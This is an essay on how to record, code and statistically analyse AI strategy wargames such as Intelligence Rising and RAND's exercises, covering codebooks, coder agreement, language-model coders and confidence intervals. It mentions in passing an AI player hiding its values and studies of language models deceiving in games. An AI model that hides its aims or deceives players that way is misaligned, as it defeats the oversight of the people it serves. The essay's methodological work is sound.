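Pooling runs over 13 months creates another difficulty. According to Smith and colleagues, RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that the world is otherwise much as it is today. Players in May 2026 had seen a year more of AI progress than players in April 2025, so they started from a different world even if the script was the same. Intelligence Rising has the same problem over a longer period, since its 43 runs began before the release of ChatGPT and continued well after it.

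These reports cover 46 runs of Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the economic games. Girven also lists a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Even if that added a handful of runs, the findings would come from a minority of the hundreds of runs RAND says it has led.

RAND Europe used the same two-turn method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model was "open-weight", meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

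One of the main issues in Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, is how a government can act against a company it has publicly funded. To do so, ministers would have to admit a failure of their own and damage a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to evaluate the model and depended on the developer's own assessment of its risks. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought that close ties between governments and companies improved coordination, but the European sessions suggest that a government with a stake in a company may hesitate to restrain it. RAND wrote the alliance between government and company into the scenario, so the three runs are evidence of how officials reason within such an alliance, but not of how often one would form.

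Officials also debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions, but they list seven. The discrepancy is harmless here, but a total can easily change when an analyst splits one topic or merges two.

### What the AI Futures Project has published

The AI Futures Project has used its exercises to inform forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) report that about 25 wargames informed the scenario in *AI 2027*, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) also list tabletop exercises among their sources for *AI 2040*, but that scenario describes what they think should happen, with humanity delaying superintelligence until 2040.

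Neither scenario comes with a count of how the exercises ended, and the project doesn't seem to have published one elsewhere. A count would help readers judge both scenarios. *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so having two endings doesn't imply that they are equally likely. A count would show how many groups of players reached something like the slowdown. For *AI 2040*, readers might want to know how often the American and Chinese players agreed to delay superintelligence, and how often they kept to the agreement.

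Such a count would still not be independent evidence for the forecast. The exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, which now sets the exercise's starting point and pace of progress. If a new group ends up where the scenario does, the players may simply have followed the path the organisers laid out.

Participants have given stories rather than a count, such as Steven Adler's account of playing the role of the AI with values he had rolled on dice. A story like this can disprove a claim that something never happens. It can also show how one decision led to the next, including the AI player's private reasoning, which a table of endings would leave out. A few detailed stories are also a good guide to what an organiser should record when starting to keep records.

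Players' stories can't establish how often anything happens, because people are more likely to write about a dramatic game than a dull one. If players published accounts of five runs out of 25, and all five ended in disaster, the share of disasters across the 25 could be anything from 20 to 100 per cent. Each player also sees only part of the game. The person playing the AI, for example, knows what it is hiding but may not know what the president's team said in private.

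Dice rolls also determine how dangerous the AI is, so even a complete tally of endings would partly reflect the odds the organisers chose. To be useful, the tally would also have to record the AI's starting values, so that readers could compare how groups fared with a well-meaning AI and with a hostile one.

### Comparing the series

| Series | Runs behind the published findings | What players can affect | What the organisers report |
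|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Research, treaties, attacks, deployment | Recurring events, mostly without numbers |
| RAND "Day After" exercises | At least 46 | Their own advice | Issues, capabilities and plans |
| RAND's European sessions | 3 | Their own advice | Issues and priorities |
| AI Futures exercise | No findings published | What companies, governments and AIs do | No tally of outcomes |

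The first three rows add up to 92 runs, but hardly any event could be counted in all of them. A team in Intelligence Rising can sign a treaty and break it, while a RAND group can only recommend one because nobody plays the other side. If no agreement ever broke down in a RAND exercise, we would learn nothing about whether agreements last.

Some complaints recur across the formats. Late negotiations in Intelligence Rising usually failed for lack of time, players in Robot Insurgency doubted they could set up diplomatic channels quickly enough, and the European officials found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. But the designers chose the time limits in every case. Half an hour of play covers two years in Intelligence Rising, and players in Robot Insurgency have two hours to deal with a global emergency.

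Players also repeatedly found that governments knew too little about AI and depended on companies for expertise. This came up in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and all three European sessions, among people from four countries. It deserves more weight than the shortage of time because it has a basis outside the games. As the players pointed out, most people with the relevant skills work in the private sector. Still, RAND built each of these scenarios around something the government didn't know. A scenario that gave officials all the technical facts from the start would show what else they found difficult.

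The exercises appear to disagree most sharply about cooperation with China. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought it vital, while in Intelligence Rising agreements on RTAI were rare and at least one party usually cheated. These results can both be right because the exercises were set up differently. RAND's players were all advising the American president, they faced a common enemy, and nobody played a Chinese official who could refuse to cooperate. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese team has its own interests, and the two powers mainly fear each other. RAND could test how much the absence of a Chinese team matters by having a second group play China's leadership and asking the two groups to agree on terms.

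## How is a played game turned into coded data?

None of the organisers discussed so far has published a table with a row for each run and a column for each kind of event. To make one, researchers have to code the games by reading the record of each run and assigning its events to defined categories such as "race" or "defection". Social scientists have long coded speeches and newspaper reports this way, but Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, found that scholars had little guidance on using wargames for research. Researchers have to take most of the method from manuals for military analysts and from work on coding other kinds of text.

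Suppose an organiser has led 40 runs of a game with four teams: the American and Chinese governments and one AI company from each country. Each run has six turns, and each team gives two orders per turn. The organiser wants to know how often players race and how often they break their agreements.

### Choosing what to count

The organiser has to decide what each row of the table represents. This unit of analysis could be a run, a team, a turn or a single order. The 40 runs contain 160 teams, 240 turns and 1,920 orders, so the choice of unit changes how large the data set looks.

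The larger numbers add less evidence than they seem to. When one company speeds up, its rival's next few orders are mostly reactions, so ten hostile orders in one run may all belong to a single dispute. Separate groups usually don't see each other's games, so the run is the safest unit for claims about how games turn out. Claims about behaviour need a smaller unit. For example, the organiser needs a row for each team to find out whether companies cheat more than governments.

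It makes sense to code individual orders where the record allows it and add them up later. Anyone can then work out from the orders whether a run contained a race, and the data keeps the orders themselves, which a table with only "race: yes" would lose.

Conversation is harder to divide into units, because a promise may take several messages. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other. Its unit is the "speaker-episode", one person's part in one stretch of talk. This unit would also suit negotiations in a strategy game.

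### Writing the codebook

The codebook contains the written definitions that coders apply. A good definition lets two people who have never spoken to each other reach the same answer, so it has to cover doubtful cases too. The organiser of the invented series might start with the definitions below, where "rivals" are teams from different countries.

| Code | What coders count | What they leave out |
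|---|---|---|
| Race (loose) | Two rivals put talent into AI capabilities in the same turn | Investment by one side only |
| Race (strict) | Two rivals each move talent to capabilities, or drop a safety measure, within a turn of learning of the other's progress, and give that progress as a reason | A reaction by one side only, or a move for some other reason |
| Agreement | Two or more teams explicitly accept an obligation about their future actions | Offers and statements of shared concern |
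| Defection | A party does something the agreement forbids, or tries to, while the agreement is in force | Plans that nobody orders, and withdrawal that the terms allow |
| Lab–government alliance | A company and a government accept an arrangement, lasting beyond the current turn, in which one gives the other money, access, protection or control | Single purchases, and rules that apply to every company |

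Coders should also record the type of alliance, since a reader may want to count research partnerships and nationalisations separately.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much a better codebook can improve agreement between coders. Three doctoral students classified 100 texts by whether they dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, then classified them again with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and advice on mixed cases. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some of the gain could have come from practice, since the students had already seen the texts. But practice can't explain why most of the recent language models that coded the same texts also agreed better with the students under the new rules.

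However, Nakamura and colleagues point out that a keyword count, which is precise enough for anyone to replicate, often misses the concept it is meant to measure. Two coders would agree perfectly on how often players used the word "race", but they would miss every team that raced without mentioning it.

### Recording the game

According to Air University's *The Structure of Wargaming*, a game's data must describe what players did, why they did it and what resulted. Players are often bad at explaining their reasons. In *Playing Against the Machine*, chat between two humans had a median length of two words, and only 3 per cent of their statements contained an identifiable rule. Organisers could therefore ask each team to write a one-line reason on every order before the facilitator resolves it.

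The record must also show what each team knew. *The Data Collection and Management Plan (The foundation of wargame design)* separates the true state of the game from the information each player should have, and asks whether anyone has logged what the players received. Applying the strict definition of a race requires such a log, because a team can't react to progress it hasn't heard about.

Appleget and Cameron (2019), in *Data Collection for Analysis*, want analysts to plan data collection before play begins. They start from questions, such as which information led a player to use nuclear weapons, then work out what data would answer each one and when in the game it should appear. They also want even the smallest professional game to have at least two staff, a facilitator to deal with the players and a scribe to take notes, because one person doing both jobs may do neither well. For example,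 a facilitator working out whether a cyberattack succeeds will probably miss what the Chinese team is whispering to its company.

An audio recording preserves the players' exact words, but it misses conversations in the corridor, and speech is hard to make out when several people talk at once. It also does not capture what the facilitator was thinking, so the scribe's log remains useful even when there is a full transcript.

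RAND has the most developed procedure of the organisers discussed here. Dedicated notetakers record the games, and analysts later compare the notes from different runs of a scenario to identify the issues on which the players' decisions depended. RAND decided before play to look for issues, capabilities and plans, so it didn't tailor these categories to what the first groups said.

However, Smith and colleagues describe no codebook for deciding when a decision "hinged" on an issue, and they report no measure of agreement between analysts. The notetakers also do some of the coding as they record, because they have to judge what a group is implying. If a notetaker leaves out a remark because it doesn't seem to concern a key issue, analysts can't code it later. RAND could find out how much this matters by putting two notetakers in the same room and comparing their lists.

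### Coding from memory

When a game has no log, researchers can ask the facilitators what happened, as the study of Intelligence Rising mostly did. Facilitators know things that a transcript lacks, such as why they let an attack succeed, but their memories are likely to be biased.

People who know how something ended tend to think it was predictable all along. This hindsight bias can affect any code that involves motives. A facilitator who saw a treaty collapse on the last turn may remember the negotiations as half-hearted from the start, even if the players were sincere. An organiser with a written log can guard against this by giving coders one turn at a time, so that they code the treaty before they learn that it collapsed.

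Dramatic endings are also easier to remember. If two runs out of 40 end in nuclear war and ten end in a dull compromise, the facilitator can probably describe both wars in detail but may have merged the compromises into one memory. The facilitator may well overestimate how often games end in war.

A less obvious problem arises when people form the categories after seeing the games, as the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising did when they sorted their recollections into clusters. Such categories will fit those games well, including patterns that arose by luck. This is a reasonable way to discover what might be worth counting. To test whether a pattern is real, the organiser of the invented series could write the codebook after reading ten of the runs, then freeze it and code the other 30. Facilitators working from memory can't do this, because they would already remember the other 30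 runs when they wrote the definitions.

### Coding one run

The scribe's log of run 17 in the invented series reads as follows.

| Turn | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both companies put most of their talent into capabilities. Neither knows what the other has ordered. |
| 2 | The US government offers its company cheap electricity in return for early access to new models. The company accepts. |
| 3 | The Chinese company announces a major advance. The American company moves its safety researchers to capabilities and gives the Chinese advance as its reason. |
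| 4 | The two governments sign a treaty. Each promises that no company in its country will build RTAI before the game ends. |
| 5 | The American company secretly starts building RTAI. Its government finds out through its early access and does nothing. |
| 6 | The Chinese company carries on with a safety project it began in turn 2. The American company deploys RTAI. |

The exchange of electricity for access in turn 2 counts as a lab–government alliance, and the treaty in turn 4 as an agreement. The run contains a race from the first turn under the loose definition but none under the strict one, because only the American company reacted to its rival.

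Defection is harder to code, because the company did what the treaty forbids but never signed it, while the US government signed but built nothing. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether to record a defection, so the codebook needs another rule. For example, a government that promises to restrain its companies could count as defecting if it learns of a breach and does nothing. Under that rule, run 17 has one defection, by the US government. Coders can find it only because the scribe noted what the government knew. Once the organiser adds the rule, the coders have to recheck every run they have already finished.

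Suppose a coder finds a race in 36 of the 40 runs under the loose definition and in 17 under the strict one. The organiser could truthfully report that players raced in 90 per cent of runs, or that they raced in fewer than half. The loose figure mostly reflects the rules, since two rivals will nearly always invest at once in a game that gives every team a stock of AI talent each turn. The strict figure depends more on the players, but it misses races in which nobody explained themselves. If the organiser publishes both figures with their definitions, readers can see how much the result depends on how "race" is defined.

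Historians of real arms races have had the same trouble. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 serious disputes preceded by an arms race escalated to war, against only 3 of 71 other disputes. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised Wallace's coding procedures and his index of arms races, and tried to replicate the result. He found that 3 of 13 disputes preceded by an arms race led to war, against 9 of 73 others. For disputes preceded by an arms race, the share that led to war fell from 82 to 23 per cent, although both men took their disputes from the same historical record.

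Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, later found that arming and escalation are associated whichever measure or set of disputes is used. The direction of the finding therefore held up much better than its size. If the frequencies in AI games behave similarly, the finding that players usually race may hold up better than any particular percentage.

### Do two coders agree?

To check the strict count, the organiser asks a second person to code the 40 runs without seeing the first person's answers.

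| | Second coder: race | Second coder: no race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: race | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| First coder: no race | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The coders agree on 30 of the 40 runs, or 75 per cent, but they would agree on some runs even if they labelled them at random. Each coder finds a race in 17 runs, or 42.5 per cent. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, both would say "race" in 0.425 × 0.425, or about 18 per cent of runs, and both would say "no race" in 0.575 × 0.575, or about 33 per cent. In total, they would agree on about 51 per cent of runs.

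Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond luck. It divides the agreement they achieved above chance by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

The coders' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, use common thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure that also works with more than two coders. They regard scores of 0.80 and above as reliable and scores below 0.67 as unreliable, so a score of 0.49 would be clearly unreliable.

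Both coders report 17 races, so a reader who saw only the totals would think they agreed completely, yet they disagree about ten of the games. To report doubtful cases more honestly, Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting them all as "no" and then all as "yes". Here that gives a range of 12 to 22 races, or 30 to 55 per cent. The range reflects only the ambiguity in the coding, not how results might differ with another 40 groups.

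Kappa can also be low when coders agree on most runs. Suppose two coders check 40 runs for nuclear war, which is rare. Both find one in 2 runs, both find none in 34, and each finds one in 2 runs where the other doesn't. They agree on 90 per cent of the runs, but both code "no war" so often that they would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports kappas between 0.32 and 0.47 for a set of incidents that mostly fell into one category, and advises reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate. The events that matter most in AI games may well be rare, so organisers should publish the full two-by-two table so that readers can calculate both.

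Coders usually settle disagreements afterwards, by discussion or by asking someone else. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) had a human and a language model label messages in 12,960 trials of a game. They disagreed on 846. A second human then labelled the disputed cases, agreeing with the first human in 611 and with the model in 223, about a quarter. In the other 12, all three gave different answers. If the researchers had treated the first human as correct, they would have missed the 223 cases where the second human agreed with the model.

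### Language models as coders

Forty runs of four hours each produce 160 hours of talk, not counting private messages. Few organisers can pay two people to read it all several times, so language models are an obvious option. Research from 2026 suggests that they can code this material, but that their performance depends heavily on what they have to code.

Marston and colleagues tested 46 model configurations on 150 invented interviews with refugees. The coder had to pick the speaker's main need from nine categories. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three people on yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues gave five models and three trained people a codebook with 72 codes for teachers' messages to an AI system. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorted AI agents'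 statements in *Among Us*, a game of hidden traitors, into five kinds of speech.

| Study and task | Measure | Humans with each other | Models with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marston and colleagues, nine categories | Alpha | 0.94 | Up to 0.92 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven easier questions | Alpha | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64, leaving out the oldest model |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven harder questions | Alpha | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44, leaving out the oldest model |
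| Liu and colleagues, 72 codes | Overlap | 0.52 | 0.30 on average |
| *Among Us* study, five categories | Raw agreement | 72% | 72% |

The measures differ, so figures are comparable only within a row. "Overlap" is the number of codes both coders chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. In most rows, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and the models do poorly where people do. Nakamura and colleagues also found that the models disagreed with one another most on the texts that people disagreed about. An organiser could use disagreement between models to decide which turns of a game a person should read first.

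The near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. In Marston and colleagues' study, each interview was an AI-written answer to a single question, whereas a strategy game lasts hours and its players bargain in several places at once and lie to each other. Several of the researchers also work for Kobo, whose data-collection platform offers AI coding.

Marston and colleagues cite earlier audits in which models confused hypothetical events with real ones and lost track of meaning from one part of a transcript to the next. These errors would be especially damaging here because players spend much of a strategy game discussing hypotheticals. For example, "We could just steal their model" is a suggestion, and whether a theft follows depends on an order and a dice roll that may come 20 minutes later.

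*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) had six models apply a frozen codebook and required a verbatim quotation for every code, so a person can check in seconds whether the quoted words are a plan or an order. The study accepted a code when at least three of the six models found it, but the models' readings aren't independent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 between models and only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and humans. Models may therefore agree on a reading that people would reject.

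A model may label the same text differently each time it is run. The *Among Us* study ran its chosen model three times over 34,882 utterances, and all three labels matched in only 40.9 per cent of cases. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* calls this variation minor because at least two of the three labels nearly always matched. But it is not minor for anyone who wants to know whether a particular promise was a lie, since about six in ten utterances received more than one label. The better models in Marston and colleagues' test chose the same theme in all seven attempts, so the instability is avoidable, at least on simpler tasks.

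Humans probably should not always be the standard, either. Liu and colleagues asked an education researcher to compare pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them. The models overlapped poorly with the human coders, but the expert showed no detectable preference, choosing the human work 51.5 per cent of the time and the models' work 48.5 per cent. For several codes, the humans agreed with each other on a reading that the expert rejected. This was one expert's judgement, but it points to a risk for AI games too. Two coders who learned the codebook from the same organiser can share the organiser's assumptions and still get an excellent kappa.

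An organiser who wants to use a model should decide in advance how good it has to be. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which had 17,930 turns of conversation to label, accepted a model only if its agreement with the human answers came within 0.05 of the agreement between two humans. The researchers set this rule before they saw any scores, so they couldn't relax it for a model they liked. For a game series, two people could code eight of the 40 runs, and the organiser could test models on those before using one to code the rest.

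### Publishing the denominators

Even perfectly coded events can mislead readers who don't know what the organiser divided the event counts by. Suppose the two governments signed a treaty in 20 of the 40 invented runs. In 12 of those 20, one government defected, and in 3 both did.

| What the organiser reports | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a defection, among all runs | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
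| Runs with a defection, among runs with a treaty | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Governments that defected, among those that signed | 18 of 40 | 45% |

The 75 per cent figure shows how often treaties fail, and the 45 per cent figure shows how far to trust a single signatory. The first row mixes the chance that players sign a treaty with the chance that they break it. If that measure were 20 per cent in a later series, players might have become more honest, or they might have signed fewer treaties.

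The organiser also has to separate "no" from "unknown". If a log shows no defection because the scribe left early, the coder should mark the run as missing, and the published table should show how many runs were missing for each code. Entering a blank as "no" makes players look more trustworthy than the record supports.

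## How much can a few dozen runs establish statistically?

Suppose the organisers of Intelligence Rising coded all 43 runs without error and found that China had invaded Taiwan in 14 of them. The 14 is hypothetical, chosen to match the facilitators' "around a third", and the other event counts below are also hypothetical unless a source is given. This count would accurately describe the games already played, but most readers would want to use it to estimate how often the invasion would happen if the organisers kept leading the same game for the same sort of players. A run frequency can estimate only this underlying rate, not the chance that China will invade Taiwan, however many runs there are.

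If the underlying invasion rate were exactly one third, a series of 43 runs would contain about 14 invasions on average, but by chance alone roughly one series in three would contain either 11 or fewer or 18 or more.

### How wide the range is

A confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a good way of calculating one in 1927. His method amounts to trying out every possible rate and keeping those that make the count unsurprising. At an underlying rate of 20 per cent, 43 runs would contain eight or nine invasions on average, so 14 would be surprisingly many. At 48 per cent they would contain 20 or 21, so 14 would be surprisingly few. For a 95 per cent interval, a rate passes if

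|observed share − rate| ≤ 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of runs)

Invasions in 14 of 43 runs are consistent with an underlying rate of about 20 to 47 per cent. So the organisers could say that invasions probably happen in fewer than half of runs, but they couldn't tell whether the true rate was a quarter or two fifths.

The facilitators' statement is weaker still, because it covers only "the most recent games". If they meant 5 of the last 15, the interval would run from about 15 to 58 per cent.

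The "95 per cent" means that if the organisers repeated the whole series many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the underlying rate. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies of how people read statistics, reports that many readers overstate how certain they can be that an interval contains the true value. The calculation allows only for luck, so a coder's mistakes, a missing record or a change in the rules halfway through the series can leave the true figure outside the range.

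Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts a margin from the observed share, but it is unreliable in small series. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency considered cooperation with China vital. The simple formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that four discussions leave no uncertainty, while Wilson's method gives 51 to 100 per cent. For the two groups out of four that discussed the public's reaction, Wilson's method gives 15 to 85 per cent, which leaves the true share almost unknown. People who test language models have the same problem with short tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes Wilson's interval as more reliable than the simple formula in small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that it was one of the two best methods for simulated yes-or-no data.

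More runs narrow an interval slowly, since halving its width takes about four times as many. The 43 runs of Intelligence Rising took nearly four years, so at the same pace the organisers would need about 15 years to reach 172. Printing the interval next to the count would take far less effort and would still be an improvement. The Strategy Bridge's *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes* asks whether a game played a hundred times would end the same way each time, and notes that reports on wargames seldom state how confident their writers are.

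### Events that never happened

An event that does not appear in 43 runs may still have an underlying rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that one run lacks the event is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 43 lack it is (1 − *p*)⁴³. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ 43, or 7 per cent, and smaller when *p* is higher. The general shortcut is called the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on an event's rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* runs without it.

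The rule works well above about 30 runs. For shorter series, it is better to solve the equation exactly. After only four runs, an event that no group produced could still happen in about half of all runs.

Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make unseen side effects look more common than they are. The 7 per cent is therefore an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

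This rule seems to apply to the finding that no team delayed deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns. However, the right value of *n* is uncertain, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues write only that the facilitator presented this choice in "almost all games". The upper limit is 7.5 per cent if that means 40 runs, or 10 per cent if it means 30.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. A city where 99 per cent of residents report that they had none is probably safer than one where only 10 per cent have replied. Facilitators filled in forms for only 17 runs. A sceptic who trusted only those runs, and assumed that each of them reached the choice, would put the upper limit on the share of groups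 that would wait at about 16 per cent, which is still low enough to be interesting.

### Runs that share a facilitator

These calculations treat the runs as independent, like coin tosses, but three people led all 43. Avin led 12 alone, Gruetzemacher 11 and Fox 10, and they shared the other ten. If one of them tends to let Chinese attacks succeed, his runs will resemble one another, and his tenth will add less information than his first.

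Education researchers meet this problem when they compare teaching methods, because students in one seminar share a teacher. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain the usual correction. It depends on the intracluster correlation, written ρ (rho), which is the share of all the variation in results that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who the teacher is. If it is 1, everyone with the same teacher gets the same result. With *m* members per group, the design effect is

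design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

and dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. In Intelligence Rising, *m* is 43 ÷ 3, or about 14.3, if the shared runs are split evenly. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 13.3 × 0.1, or about 2.3, so the 43 runs carry the information of about 18.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Interval for an event in 14 of 43 runs |
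|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 43 | 20% to 47% |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 26 | 18% to 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 18 | 16% to 55% |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 12 | 13% to 61% |

Nobody knows the real ρ for this game. Dreyhaupt and colleagues write that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, but facilitators narrate the story and decide what succeeds, so they may have more influence on a run than a teacher has on an exam mark. The 43 runs can't give a reliable estimate of ρ, because three facilitators are too few to show how much facilitators in general differ. Dreyhaupt and colleagues advise against studies with fewer than eight to ten groups. With so few facilitators, the intervals in the table are probably still too narrow.

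Trying several values for the correlation, as the table does, is a reasonable substitute. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* did this for 536 students in 12 classes because its data set no longer showed which class each student was in. The effective sample size fell to 373 with an assumed correlation of 0.01 and to 100 with 0.10. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all members of each group are identical, the effective sample size is just the number of groups, which for Intelligence Rising would be three.

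How much this matters depends on what the organisers want to predict. If the same three people led all future runs in the same proportions, their habits would be part of the game and the first row of the table would be about right. But the charity that runs the game has been training more facilitators, and a claim about the game in general has to cover them too.

Word of mouth can link runs, as facilitators can. The study's list of games includes two at Swedish conferences on 21 and 22 April 2023 and two for American think tanks on 10 and 11 July that year. Players in the second run of each pair may have heard how the first one ended. An organiser could easily record such links and check whether paired runs turn out more alike than others.

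### Runs without a record

Missing records are a separate problem, which a longer series doesn't solve. Suppose that 12 of the 17 runs with a form contain a broken agreement, and that nobody has coded the other 26. If none of those 26 contained one, the share across the series would be 12 out of 43, or 28 per cent. If all of them did, it would be 38 out of 43, or 88 per cent. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anything in between.

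The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that the width of such a range always equals the share of missing outcomes, here 26 out of 43, or 60 percentage points. With 430 runs and the same share of forms missing, the range would still be 28 to 88 per cent, so only better records can narrow it. This range describes only the games already played. If we also allow for luck by applying Wilson's method at both ends, the underlying rate could lie anywhere from 17 to 95 per cent.

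Researchers usually assume that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. Here that would mean reporting 12 out of 17, or 71 per cent. Manski regards this assumption as rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and it is doubtful for these games because the facilitators decided when to fill in a form. They may have favoured the dramatic runs, which would make 71 per cent too high, or skipped the form after the most exhausting ones, which might make it too low.

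An organiser can assume something about the missing runs without assuming that they are typical. For example, they might argue that broken agreements were at least half as common in the undocumented runs as in the documented ones, which would raise the bottom of the range from 28 to 49 per cent. Readers who reject that argument can still use the wider range starting at 28 per cent. Manski's rule is that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger.

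He also describes another way to narrow a range. Suppose incomplete records from three doctors show that between 40 and 70 per cent of the first doctor's patients survive, between 20 and 60 per cent of the second's, and between 50 and 100 per cent of the third's. If the true survival rate is the same for all three, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. Applying this method to three facilitators would require assuming that an event is equally likely whoever leads the run. That amounts to setting ρ to zero, which few people who have watched a facilitator at work would accept.

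The organisers could more easily narrow the range by coding their client reports as well. This could leave as few as about 15 runs undocumented, which would reduce the range from 60 percentage points to about 35.

### Comparing two kinds of run

Many of the most useful questions about these games are comparisons, such as whether treaties collapse more often when the players are students, or whether groups raced less after the release of ChatGPT. Comparing two frequencies takes far more runs than estimating one, because chance affects both of the frequencies being compared.

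Clients paid for 22 of the runs in the list of games, and the other 21 were free. Suppose the underlying rate of broken agreements is 40 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other, a very large difference. Under the usual test, a difference counts as "significant" if luck alone would produce one at least that big less than 5 per cent of the time. With about 21 runs on each side, the test would detect this difference only about half the time. The rest of the time, the organisers would report no significant difference, and many readers would take that to mean there was none.

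The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of a test, and researchers usually aim for 80 or 90 per cent.

| Underlying rates in the two groups | Runs needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 22 |
| 40% and 70% | 42 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 |

A series of 43 runs, split in half, can reliably detect only a difference as large as a doubling. These figures also assume that the runs are independent. If one facilitator led most of the paid runs and another led most of the free ones, the comparison would be even weaker, and it would be hard to tell whether a difference came from payment or from the facilitator.

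Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 21 runs on each side, the observed gap usually has to reach seven runs, or 33 percentage points, to be significant, while the true gap in the example is 30 points. An organiser who published only significant results would therefore tend to exaggerate the difference, even without making any mistakes.

Researchers who can automate their games don't have this problem. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), a study of chess programs playing against themselves, calculates that detecting an effect of eight percentage points with 80 per cent power takes about 1,215 games for each combination of opening and playing strength. Its full design calls for 98,000 games, which a chess program can play without a break. A facilitator would need more than 5,000 hours to run Intelligence Rising 1,215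 times.

The 5 per cent threshold is a convention, and Manski objects to basing decisions on it. He argues that statistical theory gives no reason for choosing that figure, and that the test doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A government deciding whether to spend a little money on treaty verification might sensibly act on a difference that fails the test, but it would want much stronger evidence before nationalising a company.

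### Searching many themes

The facilitators' form covers eleven themes. Suppose an organiser tests whether each theme differs between paid and free runs, and none really does. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so if the themes are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. An organiser who also compared online runs with in-person ones, and early runs with late ones, would have 33 tests and, under the same assumptions, an 82 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

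The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With eleven themes, the threshold falls from 5 per cent to about 0.45 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent. But the stricter threshold also makes real differences easier to miss. The chance of detecting the gap between 40 and 70 per cent falls from about one in two to less than one in five.

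Searching for patterns from memory carries the same risk, even without any calculation. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising sorted what they remembered into twelve clusters, which can form 66 pairs. Even if none of the pairs were related, testing each at the 5 per cent level would flag about three of them. The facilitators report several links, such as one between nationalisation, treaties and good endings, and these may well be real. But they don't report how many other combinations they considered and dropped, so readers can't correct for the search.

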